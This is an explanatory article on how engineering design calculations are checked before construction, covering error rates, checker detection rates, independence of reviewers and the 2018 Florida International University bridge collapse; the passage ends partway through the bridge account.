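# Verifying Engineering Design Calculations Before Production, and How Errors Get Through

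## What a design calculation is and when an error in it becomes expensive

A design calculation is the arithmetic or computer analysis that predicts whether a design will do what its owner requires. Before a floor or a ship is built, engineers calculate whether the floor will carry the people who stand on it or whether the ship will float upright. A mistake that may take an afternoon to correct while the design is still a computer file can take months to correct once a yard has welded the steel. If nobody notices the mistake, the structure may fail with people on it. So engineers check each other's calculations, submit them to outside authorities for approval, and test what they can, but some mistakes still get through.

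### One bridge from requirement to service

In an invented example, a town council wants pedestrians to be able to cross a canal at a certain spot. Somebody turns that into requirements for a small footbridge: a deck 2 metres wide, open to crowds, that lasts a set number of decades. An engineer chooses a steel arch with the deck hanging from it on pairs of vertical rods, and estimates the loads, mainly the weight of the deck and the people on it. The engineer then calculates the force in each part under those loads and compares it with what the part can bear. The results go into drawings for the workshop. A second engineer checks the calculations and drawings, the future owner approves them, a contractor builds the bridge, somebody inspects or tests it, and it opens.

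UK road authorities follow a formal version of this sequence. The national standard for it is *Technical approval of highway structures*, part of the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges. At Warwickshire County Council, for example, the parties begin with an "approval in principle", which settles the structural form, materials, design method and technical standards. Detailed design and its check come next, followed by acceptance of the construction drawings, certification that the finished works comply, and handover to the highway authority.

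The signatories of Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* certify that they have used "reasonable professional skill and care" with a view to securing a design that follows the agreed approval. This covers less than an outsider might assume, because they vouch for how they worked and do not guarantee that the numbers are right.

### Where commitment falls

Commitment is the point after which correcting the design means rebuilding, recalling or losing something already made or released. The footbridge reaches that point when the contractor pours the foundations and the workshop cuts the steel. A ship puts more at risk, and its stages are easier to see.

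*Navy Shipbuilding* (2024), a report from Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how commercial yards organise the work. The builder first completes "basic and functional" design, which means fixing the steel structure, getting the safety systems approved, and routing the main electrical, water and other systems through the hull. The design counts as stable only when these steps are complete. Detail design then turns the 3D model into work instructions for each part of the ship. Construction begins when the yard cuts steel plates and welds them into blocks, which are whole or partial compartments that workers fit out with pipes and ladders. The yard joins the blocks in a drydock, floods the dock to float the ship, finishes the fitting-out alongside a quay, and takes the ship on sea trials before delivery. Classification societies, which maintain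 technical standards for ships, approve the design and supervise construction.

For a ship, the natural point to mark commitment is the first cut in the steel, though changes keep getting more expensive long afterwards. GAO's *Best Practices in Shipbuilding* (2009) describes a rule of thumb among shipbuilders, the "1-3-8 rule": a job that takes one hour in a workshop takes three hours once the panels form a block, and eight once the block is in place or the ship is afloat. Some builders use slightly different figures, and the ratios are higher for densely equipped ships. The rule applies to work done for the first time. Correcting an error costs more, because someone has to remove the old work first.

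Late changes are sometimes manageable. About six months before delivery of the cruise ship *Wonder of the Seas*, its buyer, Royal Caribbean, decided to replace a themed restaurant that the yard had already built and installed. According to GAO, the job took about three months, at the buyer's expense, and did not threaten the delivery date. A mistake in the hull girders would be harder to correct at that stage, because the girders support the ship and the yard would already have built over them.

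Shipbuilders who cut steel before the design is stable take this risk across the whole ship. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that construction of the US Navy's first Constellation-class frigate started before the design was complete, and that delivery would probably be delayed by at least three years. Ships run late for many reasons, so the early start may not account for the whole delay. GAO drew a more explicit link for a class of US Coast Guard cutters. According to gCaptain's *Navy and Coast Guard Keep Building Ships Before the Blueprints Are Finished*, GAO found that starting without a stable design led to rework, which delayed deliveries. Delivery of the first cutter slipped from June 2023 to late 2026 at the earliest. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2024) asked Congress to consider requiring certification that basic and functional design is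 complete before construction of a naval ship starts, and by February 2026 Congress had acted on part of that request.

NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's engineering handbook, reproduces a curve in which a project spends about 15% of its life-cycle cost during design, but the design determines about 75% of it. NASA gives these figures as an example that will vary from project to project. The owner can still avoid most of the cost determined by the design by redesigning. Commitment, as used here, starts later, when the thing exists and redesigning it is no longer enough.

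The maker of a mass-produced product such as a kettle, by contrast, can build ten of them, boil them dry, drop them on a stone floor and change the design every week for the price of some scrap. The first real commitment comes when a toolmaker cuts the steel moulds for the plastic parts. A much larger one comes when the kettles go on sale, because any fault in the design is then in every kettle sold. Testing each kettle as it leaves the production line does little to catch such a fault. In the scheme of NASA's *Product Verification*, engineers verify a design once, however many units follow. Each unit then gets a smaller set of acceptance tests to show that its workmanship conforms to the verified design, so a unit that faithfully reproduces a design error will pass.

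### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a calculation or product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which establishes that the model and the requirements fit the real conditions of use. NASA defines verification as proving that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

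Suppose a customer orders a wardrobe 240 centimetres high and 60 deep for a bedroom with a ceiling 245 centimetres high. The joiner builds it to those dimensions, which the customer can verify with a tape measure in a minute. However, the wardrobe arrives lying on its back, and it jams against the ceiling when the carriers try to stand it up, because its diagonal is the square root of 240² + 60², or about 247 centimetres. The joiner made no error, and measuring the wardrobe against the order would not have revealed the problem. To find it, somebody had to consider the room and how the wardrobe would get into it.

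The same gap exists for calculations. A checker can confirm every line of the footbridge calculation against a requirement for pedestrians, but the bridge will still be wrong if the council plans to drive a snow plough over it.

### Demand, capacity and the safety factor

A strength calculation compares two quantities. Demand is the force that the loads put on a part, and capacity is the force that the part can bear. The footbridge has a pair of rods every 4 metres, one on each side of the 2-metre deck, so each rod holds up a piece of deck 4 metres long and 1 metre wide. Allow 5 kilonewtons of people per square metre, which is a dense crowd (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms), and 2.5 for the deck itself. Then:

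- demand on one rod = 4 × 5 + 4 × 2.5 = 30 kilonewtons
- capacity of a rod 16 millimetres thick = 201 square millimetres of steel × 275 newtons per square millimetre, the stress at which this steel starts to stretch for good = about 55 kilonewtons

The rod passes because its capacity exceeds the demand. More generally, a structure is reliable when its resistance R is larger than the combined load effect S, and its probability of failure is the probability that R − S is zero or less (Ren, 2024, *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, dissertation, Delft University of Technology).

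Both numbers are uncertain because steel bars vary slightly in strength, a festival crowd may pack tighter than the designer allowed, and the calculation simplifies how forces travel through the bridge. Engineers therefore require calculated capacity to exceed calculated demand by a ratio called the safety factor. Modern design codes usually split it into partial factors, which raise the loads and reduce the strengths separately. With round figures of 1.5 on load and 1.1 on strength, the rod must carry 45 kilonewtons and its reduced capacity is 50. It still passes, but a rod 14 millimetres thick would not.

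*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, says these factors cover variability and uncertainty in geometry, materials and loads, and in the modelling of load and resistance. They do not cover uncertainty from human error, which the literature widely regards as the main cause of structural failures.

Suppose the designer sizes the rods using the correct factors but the wrong load. If the designer forgets the deck's own weight and works with 20 kilonewtons instead of 30, a 14-millimetre rod passes. Its real capacity is about 42 kilonewtons, so the bridge stands even with a full crowd on it. But the allowance for weak steel and heavy crowds has shrunk from 84% of the demand to about 41% without anyone knowing. If the designer instead reads the wrong column of a table and takes the weight of the deck alone,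 10 kilonewtons, a 10-millimetre rod passes, with a real capacity of under 22 kilonewtons. The empty bridge stands, but the rods begin to give when the deck is a little more than half full.

A generous safety factor absorbs some errors, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't affect how often people make them or how large they are. The review quotes the engineer Allen's view that safety factors help but are "essentially ineffective" against most failures due to human error. It also cites a warning by Ellingwood, another researcher in the field, that reliability figures are likely to be too optimistic if they leave out such errors.

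Robert Bea, a professor of naval architecture and civil engineering at Berkeley, found no indication that larger factors would be an effective or efficient defence against errors in ship structures (*The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability*, Ship Structure Committee, 1994). For the footbridge to survive the misread table with nothing in reserve, the combined factor would have to rise from 1.65 to 3. That would mean nearly twice as much steel in every rod of every bridge, including those whose designers read the table correctly. A larger factor also doesn't help when a designer never calculates some part, because there is no number to multiply. Bea recommended preventing errors where possible, finding and removing them by checks, and designing structures that tolerate the ones that remain.

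### Six kinds of error

Ren reviews classifications of design errors by cause, by project phase and by who made the error. Some are detailed enough to separate single tasks, such as looking up a value in a table. Six kinds of error are enough for following an error through the checks meant to stop it. All the examples come from the invented footbridge.

- Wrong input: the designer takes the weight of the deck from a brochure for a lighter deck.
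- Wrong model: the calculation shares the load equally among all the rods, although the short ones near the ends of the arch are stiffer and take more of it.
- Wrong arithmetic: the designer squares the rod's diameter where the formula needs the radius, and gets four times the real area of steel.
- Omission: the designer sizes the rods and never gets round to the bolts that fasten them to the deck.
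- Miscommunication: the calculation gives 16-millimetre rods, and the draughtsman writes 10 on the drawing.
- A condition nobody thought to check: a light, steady wind sets the thin rods vibrating, and after two winters they crack from fatigue.

These categories overlap. If one office sends a weight in pounds and another reads it as kilograms, the result is a wrong input caused by miscommunication. An omission can also resemble an unconsidered condition, but it is an omission if somebody knew the missing check was needed. Every engineer knows that bolts need a calculation, so a careful reader can notice that it is missing from the file, but nothing in the file would alert that reader to a wind load nobody had considered.

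Which check can find an error depends largely on the kind of error. A checker who redoes the sums will find the squared diameter but not the error in the brochure weight, because they will put the same weight into the same formula. A checker who compares the drawing with the calculation will find the 10-millimetre rods but not an error in the model.

### Why a one-off structure leans on its calculations

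A carmaker doesn't have to trust its calculations as much as a town ordering a single footbridge does, because it can test real cars to failure under conditions it chooses. If it wrecks 50 cars in crash tests and then sells half a million, it has lost one car for every ten thousand sold. The town cannot break a footbridge first, and the public will use the only one it builds. Forensic engineers at Hawkins note that almost every construction project is a prototype, because the shape, location and team differ each time. According to NASA, engineers generally use analysis for verification when no prototype or finished product is available. For a bridge or the first ship of a class, neither is available while changes are still cheap.

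Designers of one-off structures can get some physical evidence by testing a single rod or towing a model hull through a tank. They can also draw on existing structures and ships. GAO found that commercial shipbuilders base new ships on existing designs and settle the major technical risks through tests, models and simulations before signing a contract. But the engineering historian Addis observes that innovation in structures more often means building something familiar that goes beyond previous experience, such as a longer span or a much lighter roof, than inventing a new type. An earlier bridge is good evidence about the next one only as far as the two are alike, and the effects that decide whether a longer span is safe may have been too small to notice in the shorter one.

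Tests on the finished structure come too late to replace the calculation. Sea trials, and stability tests in which weights are shifted across a floating ship, test the real ship, which a calculation cannot do. But by then the ship is already built, and the remedy for a bad result is to cut it open, add ballast, restrict its use or scrap it.

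## How often calculations are wrong and how many errors a check finds

How far a town can trust the design calculation for a footbridge depends on how often designers make errors and on the share of those errors that a check finds, called the detection rate. Researchers have measured both, but mostly on small tasks and often with students, because planting errors in real bridges would be unsafe.

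### Errors in single steps

In the early 1980s R. E. Melchers, an engineer at Monash University in Australia, gave 423 engineering students three tasks common in structural design. They looked up values in tables, did short calculations and ranked numbers, as a designer does when picking the smallest steel bar that is big enough. Stewart (1992) reports in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* that the students made errors in 1.26% of table look-ups, 1.28% of single arithmetic operations and 1.35% of rankings. The error rate for calculations grew roughly in proportion to the number of operations, so a formula with five operations came out wrong about 6.4% of the time.

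Melchers allowed for rounding by counting a result as wrong only if it was off by more than 2.5%. The safety factor on the footbridge rods would absorb an error of 3%, but the students also misplaced decimal points, which changes an answer by a factor of ten or more.

Stewart later surveyed 25 small design tasks of similar complexity and found an average error rate of 0.0163, or one error in about 61 tasks. Ren and colleagues say this broadly agrees with Melchers's results. Beeby and Taylor, whose 1973 surveys Stewart used, had practising engineers read values off design charts, and 2% of the readings were more than 3% out. Following a curve by eye is harder than reading a table, so this doesn't show that professionals are worse than students, but it gives little reason to think they are much better at this kind of task.

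### From one step to a whole calculation

Suppose a design calculation has 100 steps, and each independently has a 1.63% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.9837^100, or about 19%. So about 81% of such calculations would contain at least one error, and they would contain 1.6 errors on average.

That figure is calculated as if all designers were equally careful, and Stewart's data suggest they aren't. He fitted three statistical models to his survey data, and the best fit was the beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of an error varies. In an extreme case with invented numbers, half the designers make errors in 0.3% of steps and the other half in 2.96%. The average error rate per step is still 0.0163, but only about 60% of 100-step calculations now contain an error, because the errors are concentrated in the careless half's work. A long, unchecked calculation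 is still more likely than not to contain an error.

### What designers catch themselves

Designers review their own calculations, which is called a self-check, and Stewart included a simple version of this in a simulation of someone designing a reinforced concrete beam. The design takes eleven steps, from looking up load factors to choosing the steel bars. At each step, a random number determines whether the designer makes an error, based on the measured error rates, and then how large the error is. If a result looks unreasonable, the simulated designer redoes the last step, then several steps, and finally the whole design. Stewart ran the simulation many times and counted the errors.

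Before these corrections 86% of the designs were free of errors, and afterwards 93%. The corrections worked far better on some kinds of error than on others:

| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a list | 12 | 12 | 1% |
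| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

A calculation mistake can put the answer out by a factor of 100, which makes the beam look absurd. But someone who misreads a table usually takes the value next to the right one, which looks just as sensible. Almost nothing corrects an error in the choice of bars, because that choice comes after the simulated designer's last check that the result is reasonable.

The overall 73% is somewhat suspect because the simulated designer accepts a beam depth only if it is within 50% of the correct one, which requires a rough idea of the answer in advance. Stewart admits that the definition of "reasonable" is highly subjective. Designers who are inexperienced or working on something unfamiliar may not have that rough idea. The gap between the rows of the table is easier to believe, since asking whether a number looks right works well for finding a misplaced decimal point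 but poorly for finding a value taken from the wrong row.

### A second person

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) collected data on three kinds of check: self-checks, detailed checks by another person, and overview checks, in which the checker considers the design as a whole without following every line. For self-checks, they had students reassess their own examination answers. For the other two, they surveyed practising engineers. They related the success of each check to the size of the error, the time spent and the checker's experience. The data were limited, and they called the results preliminary.

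In one survey from this period, practising structural engineers checked a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several planted errors. The researchers compared each error's detection rate with its size, its effect on the design and the time the engineers spent checking. They concluded that the mathematical models of checking then in use were too simple.

Kupfer and Rackwitz had proposed one such model, in which the share of errors found approaches 100% exponentially as checking time increases. If a check finds 60% of the errors in the first hour, it finds 60% of the remainder in each later hour, reaching a total of 84% after two. The same arithmetic applies to a series of checkers who each have a 60% chance of spotting any given error, regardless of what the others missed. The model implies that practically every error will be found with enough time or enough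 checkers.

In *Error control in member design*, Stewart and Melchers simulated the design of a rafter for a steel-framed building. They found that two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error, and that checks raised reliability most effectively when they found between 60% and 90% of the errors. Nowak took the cost of checking into account and put the best number of checks at one or two. But according to Ren and colleagues, Nowak used a model of repeated independent checks, so the result depends on that assumption.

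de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. In their model the designer, and then a superior, compares the result with what seems realistic and sends it back if it doesn't fit. After two attempts the design goes ahead anyway. Without any check, 78% of the designs were free of errors. The designer's own check raised this to 85%, and the superior's to 89%.

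A check can miss most errors and still remove most of the risk of failure, provided that it finds the big ones. The designer's check caught about a third of the faulty designs (7 of every 22), and the superior's check caught about a quarter of those that remained (4 of 15). Yet adding the superior's check cut the calculated probability of failure from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 for a beam in a frame, and from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000 for a single beam. This is because the superior caught almost all the designs with far too little steel, which are the dangerous ones.

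The designer's experience mattered less. Experienced designers produced error-free designs 92% of the time and inexperienced designers 89%, and the experienced designers did not make fewer of the errors that leave very little steel in the beam. De Haan and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to how simple the task was.

They also warn that the results are useful only relative to each other, because the model's error probabilities are subjective and nobody has calibrated them against real cases. The 78% is therefore not a measurement of Dutch engineers. Even the relative results vary, though adding supervision to a self-check helps a good deal in both the paper and the master's thesis that preceded it. The thesis, De Haan's *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.0 for the benefit, while the failure probabilities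 in the paper imply about 3 to 5.

### Three people and one spreadsheet

Spreadsheets give more direct evidence, because a researcher can plant errors in one and give the same file to many people. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), students working alone found about 60% of the planted errors, and groups of three found about 80%. In another experiment, inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, that people had made while building the spreadsheets. So the detection rate for individuals doesn't seem to result from using planted errors.

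The groups of three found fewer errors than they would have if their members had searched independently, meaning that one person missing an error didn't change the chance that another would miss it. Each person misses 40% of the errors, so all three would miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and the group would find about 94%. The real groups missed 20%, about three times as many.

At an error rate of 0.0163 per step, about 10% of 100-step calculations still contain at least one error if three checkers find 94% of the errors, compared with about 28% if they find 80%.

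The groups may have missed errors because some errors are harder to see than others. This is a simpler explanation than members deferring to each other or leaving the work to somebody else, since Panko's students inspected the spreadsheet alone before they met, and the meetings mostly pooled what they had already found. Suppose each person finds 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of both. Each person then finds 60% on average, as observed. Three people together find 99.9% of the easy errors and 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall, without any of them influencing the others.

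A more pessimistic explanation also fits these observations. Perhaps nobody can see a fifth of the errors, and each person finds three-quarters of the rest. That gives the same detection rates of 60% for one person and 79% for three. Ten checkers would find nearly 99% of the errors under the first explanation but only 80% under the second, and adding more people wouldn't raise that figure. Because both explanations fit the rates for one person and for three, a project manager can't use those rates to decide whether a fourth checker is worth paying for.

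### Errors that designer and checker share

Errors like those in the invisible fifth arise in ordinary engineering projects. The footbridge's checker, for example, takes the wrong brochure weight from the designer. This is a shared error, meaning one that designer and checker both make or both inherit from a common source. Two engineers can also share an error without speaking to each other, for instance because both learned the same faulty rule of thumb or because the problem leads most people to make the same mistake.

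John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well separate work protects against this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Software engineers had hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using whichever answer the majority of versions gave. If the versions fail independently, the majority will hardly ever be wrong. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

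Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. The programs were good individually, and several never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two of them failed together, far more often than if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs as many as eight failed. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. If each program fails once in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in a million. If one in ten of each program's failures falls on an input that also defeats the other, both fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times more often. Testing each program alone would not reveal this, because each would still fail once in 1,000 inputs.

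In later work, programmers wrote checks into the programs themselves to test whether the results made sense as the program ran. The programmers differed greatly in how well they designed these checks. Some put them in the wrong place, and quite a few checks reported errors that didn't exist. Even so, the checks exposed faults that comparing 28 versions over a million inputs had not.

The 27 students wrote software from one specification, which differs from a designer and a checker working on a structure, but the mechanism isn't specific to software. It requires only a problem with some parts harder than others and people with similar training, and design offices have both.

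### Working engineers and real failures

Student results probably apply to professionals most closely for slips, such as misreading a row or pressing the wrong key. The 2% error rate among Beeby and Taylor's professional chart readers supports this. The conclusions also don't depend on the exact rates. When Stewart cut all the error rates in the beam simulation to a quarter, the average failure probability was still about twice that of designs with no errors.

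The small-task results carry over less well to judgement. Melchers argued that the error rate is "clearly related to task complexity", and none of the small tasks involves deciding how a structure carries its load or which loads matter. For a calculation, de Haan and colleagues used estimates ranging from about 1 error in 39,000 when it is completely routine to 1 in 50 when the engineer has to reason it out. They adapted these estimates from a method for operating tasks and scaled them partly by comparison with Stewart's results, so the estimates don't independently confirm the Australian data. Ren, Nane and colleagues used structured expert judgement for the Dutch construction industry in *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*.

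Programs now do much of the arithmetic that Melchers's students did by hand, and they don't misplace decimal points. The engineer still chooses the model and enters the loads, and a glance at the answer is less likely to reveal mistakes in either step.

Spreadsheet experiments may overstate or understate how many errors an engineer would find. The inspectors know or suspect that the sheet contains errors and have nothing else to do, whereas a busy engineer checking a respected colleague's work expects it to be correct. But the engineer knows how a beam should behave, while a student inspector may know little about the business that the spreadsheet describes. It isn't clear which effect is larger. A 60% detection rate for one careful checker is a reasonable starting guess, but it hasn't been measured in practising engineers.

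Matousek and Schneider (1976) investigated 800 failures from the files of insurance companies. According to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014), they concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. They made that judgement after the failures, when they already knew where to look, so it probably overstates what the missing checks would have found.

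A bigger problem with failure records is that they seldom include errors caught in time. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) covers 275 errors described by consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. In about three-quarters of the cases, the error came to light because the structure collapsed (39 cases) or cracked, leaked, sagged or otherwise showed distress (172 cases). Checkers are unlikely to report the wrong numbers they correct, so these figures don't mean that checks catch only a quarter of errors.

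In Dutch data, the share of mistakes classed as design errors varies widely by source. Terwel and colleagues compared three collections totalling 741 cases. In a confidential reporting scheme, where most of the mistakes had not yet done any damage, 65% were design errors. In a collection of newspaper reports, 16% were design errors and another 16% combined several kinds of error. The three collections together cover only a small fraction of all mistakes, since by one estimate 20,000 building mistakes occur in the Netherlands each year.

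Records sometimes show the effect of a missing check. In 2003, five balconies of a new apartment building in Maastricht collapsed and killed two people. Experts traced the collapse to a small concrete ridge under a column. The ridge broke under combined bending and concentrated load. A criminal court fined the engineer responsible for the design €22,500, partly because the ridge's detailing had not been adequately checked.

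Although errors are common, few structures fail in use, as Hauser (1979) notes in *Lessons From European Failures*, a review of the investigation of about 800 cases. From the Dutch newspaper reports, Terwel and colleagues estimate that a resident's chance of dying in a structural failure is roughly one in 90 million a year. They attribute this partly to real structures redistributing forces in ways that the calculation ignores, and to materials usually being better than the designer assumes. A structure in trouble also often cracks or sags first, which gives people time to get out. Because these factors protect against many errors of moderate size, the absence of a failure is not evidence that the calculations were right.

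### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated failure probability applies only if the calculation is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out what follows in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very small risks of very large disasters, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

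P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the risk if the argument holds, weighted by the chance that it does. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. Suppose the engineers calculate a risk of one in a million, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is

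0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the calculated risk, and ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw. If the engineers refine the design until the calculated risk is one in a billion, the total hardly moves below one in 100,000.

In Stewart's beam simulation, about 7% of the designs for a 10-metre beam still had an error after self-correction. The average failure probability was about 50 in 1,000 for these designs and about 0.9 in 1,000 for designs without errors. The average over all designs was 4.5 in 1,000, and the faulty 7% accounted for about four-fifths of it.

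The formula also gives the reduction in risk from checking. In the one-in-a-million example, a check that finds 80% of the flaws cuts the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, and the total risk from 11 to 3 in a million. Three independent checkers who each find 60% of the flaws would together find 94%, which cuts the total risk to 1.6 in a million. Engineers who assume 94% when their checkers find 80% will report about half the true risk.

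The two numbers that matter most here, the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is, are the hardest to get. Nobody can calculate the first from the argument itself, and the second depends on which flaw it is. Error and detection rates like those above allow a rough guess for routine slips, but there is hardly any data for a load that nobody thought of.

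## Choosing who checks and how independent they must be

The footbridge's designer could check the calculation alone or give it to a colleague, another team in the same firm, or a different firm. A more independent checker usually costs more but is worth paying for, because people who share an office, a program or a brochure also tend to share errors. Independence doesn't guarantee a good check, though. In 2018 a bridge in Florida fell onto a busy road after an outside firm using its own software had certified the design.

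### From the designer to an outside firm

A self-check may take the designer only a few hours, but it catches absurd answers better than plausible wrong ones. A designer who trusted the brochure's figure for the deck's weight the first time will probably trust it again.

A colleague's check takes a senior engineer's time, which is harder to spare. *Quality Assurance for Structural Engineering Firms* (Schwinger, 2009) recommends several such reviews during a project, so that mistakes are found while they are easy to correct. The reviewer can't recalculate thousands of beams, so he or she designs a few typical ones by hand. If these match the computer's designs, the rest are probably right too, as long as they use the same inputs.

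Schwinger, the quality manager of an American engineering firm, expects such reviews to find wrong loads, missing details and forces with no continuous path to the foundations. In one of his examples, the designers moved a beam off a column to make room for a floor opening, so a girder had to carry it. Nobody updated the load shown at the end of the girder, and the moved beam partly covered the figure on the drawing. The load appeared to be about 49 kilonewtons, but the correct figure was about 690.

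A colleague might also notice that nobody had sized the footbridge's bolts, though Schwinger warns that omissions are often the hardest errors to find. But the colleague uses the same design guides and software as the designer, so if the office spreadsheet divides the load equally among the rods, both may accept it without question.

A separate team in the same firm can find an error in the designer's model if it builds its own model instead of opening the designer's. The firm then pays for a second analysis by engineers who could have been earning fees on another project. The two teams still share the firm's training and standard details, and a director who wants the drawings finished quickly can put pressure on both.

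An outside firm with its own model is more likely to question the first firm's habits. Three firms bid $63,000, $85,000 and $110,000 to review the design of the Florida bridge, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019). The highest bidder initially allowed ten weeks for the review. Even this kind of check depends on what the checker knows and is told. If the council's requirements mention only pedestrians, the outside firm may never consider the snow plough.

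### Technical and commercial independence

A checker is technically independent if they reach their own answer using their own model, inputs they have traced to their origin, and preferably different software. Commercial independence depends on who appoints the checker, who pays them, and who can take the work elsewhere if the answer is unwelcome.

A checker can be technically independent of the designer without being commercially independent, or the reverse. Technical independence affects which errors the checker can see, while commercial independence affects how hard they look and whether they insist on a correction. A government engineer who checks the designer's calculation line by line has no commercial reason to please the designer, but will inherit any error in the designer's model. An outside firm may build its own excellent model and still hesitate to ask for another month if the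 designer is paying.

### How four systems arrange it

Germany puts the most weight on commercial independence. Its state-recognised checking engineers are individuals who have proved their experience and knowledge to the authorities. In the traditional arrangement, the building authority hires the checking engineer and the fee follows a public scale, so the engineer doesn't depend on the designer for work or compete for it on price. The rules vary among the German states, and sometimes the building's owner hires the engineer instead.

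*Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022) describes the reviewer as a trustee of the public administration. A parallel system supervises construction. According to the paper, the review is often the last line of defence because more parties now share the design work, use complex software and work under time pressure. The paper's contributors include a board member of the checking engineers' association.

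UK highway authorities vary the checker's distance with the difficulty of the structure. Their technical approval standard has four categories:

| Category | Structures | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor and simple | Another engineer, who may be in the design team |
| 1 | Simple | Another engineer, who may be in the design team |
| 2 | Between categories 1 and 3 | A separate team, which may be in the same firm |
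| 3 | Complex or unusual | A separate firm |

The parties agree on the check category at the "approval in principle" stage, before detailed design. The highway authority must accept the firm that carries out a category 3 check, but the designer's side may propose and pay that firm. The UK system therefore does more to assure the checker's technical independence than its commercial independence.

The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, have a similar scale. The first edition of EN 1990, the standard on which the others rest, describes three "design supervision levels" in an advisory annex. At the lowest level the designer checks their own work, at the middle level other people in the same organisation check it, and at the highest level a different organisation does. The levels rise with the consequences of failure, so a grandstand needs a more independent checker than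 a barn. The second-generation EN 1990, published in 2023, calls them "design check levels" and keeps the progression from self-checking to normal and then extended independent checking. It pairs them with levels for the designer's qualifications and experience. The scheme is still in an advisory annex, and each country decides how to use it.

For ships, a classification society checks much of the design through plan approval. The yard submits drawings and calculations, and the society's engineers compare them with its published rules, often using its own software. They approve the plans or return them with comments, and its surveyors then follow the construction. This is a fairly strong technical check on whatever the rules cover. However, the yard pays the society for approving a new ship, the owner pays for later surveys, and both can switch to a competitor. Societies can relax their standards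 only so far to win customers, because governments that delegate work to them audit them and insurers care which society has classed a ship.

### The Florida bridge

Florida International University wanted a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami. The contractor, MCM, hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design it, and the university hired another firm, Bolton Perez, to inspect the construction. The main span was 53 metres long, with a concrete deck and a concrete canopy above it. A single row of sloping and upright concrete members joined the two along the middle. NTSB investigators found no other bridge like it. If one of these members failed, the whole span would fall, because the load had no other path.

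The joint that failed was at the north end, where sloping member 11 met upright member 12 and the deck. Member 11 lay at about 32 degrees to the deck. It pressed down on the deck and pushed along it, towards the end of the bridge, about 1.6 times as hard. The builders had cast the members onto deck concrete that had already hardened, so the joint relied on friction and on the steel bars that crossed it. FIGG calculated its resistance to sliding with a formula from the national bridge code, which in this case came down to:

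resistance = 0.9 × friction factor × (steel area × steel strength + downward force)

FIGG miscalculated both demand and capacity. It had built four computer models of the bridge. The two it used for the joints gave a sliding force of under 4,450 kilonewtons at the north end, while another gave about 8,900. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span with different software and got between 8,000 and 8,200. FIGG therefore already had a roughly correct result, and the investigators couldn't establish why its engineers ignored it.

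The capacity error came partly from misapplying a safety factor. Designers normally increase a bridge's weight by 25% in the calculation, because weight usually works against the structure. At this joint, weight also helped by pressing the two surfaces together, so increasing it overstated the joint's capacity. FIGG used the increased weight there and included the weight of pedestrians, who might not be on the bridge. These and related choices made the calculated capacity about 20% too high. The design had about 31 square centimetres of steel crossing the joint under member 11, and the corrected calculation showed that it needed about 84 square centimetres more. Professional engineers at FIGG had signed and checked the original calculations.

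Florida's transportation department required an outside review because the design was unusual. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside firm. After the department insisted, FIGG approached Louis Berger, which bid $110,000. After lower bids came in, Louis Berger accepted $61,000 and cut the time from ten weeks to seven, although the written scope of work did not change.

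Louis Berger built its own model in a program that FIGG hadn't used. But it modelled only the finished bridge and left out the construction stages, including the one in which the main span stood alone on its supports. It also calculated the forces in the members without checking the joints between them. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". Louis Berger still certified in February 2017 that it had verified the plans and that they met the requirements.

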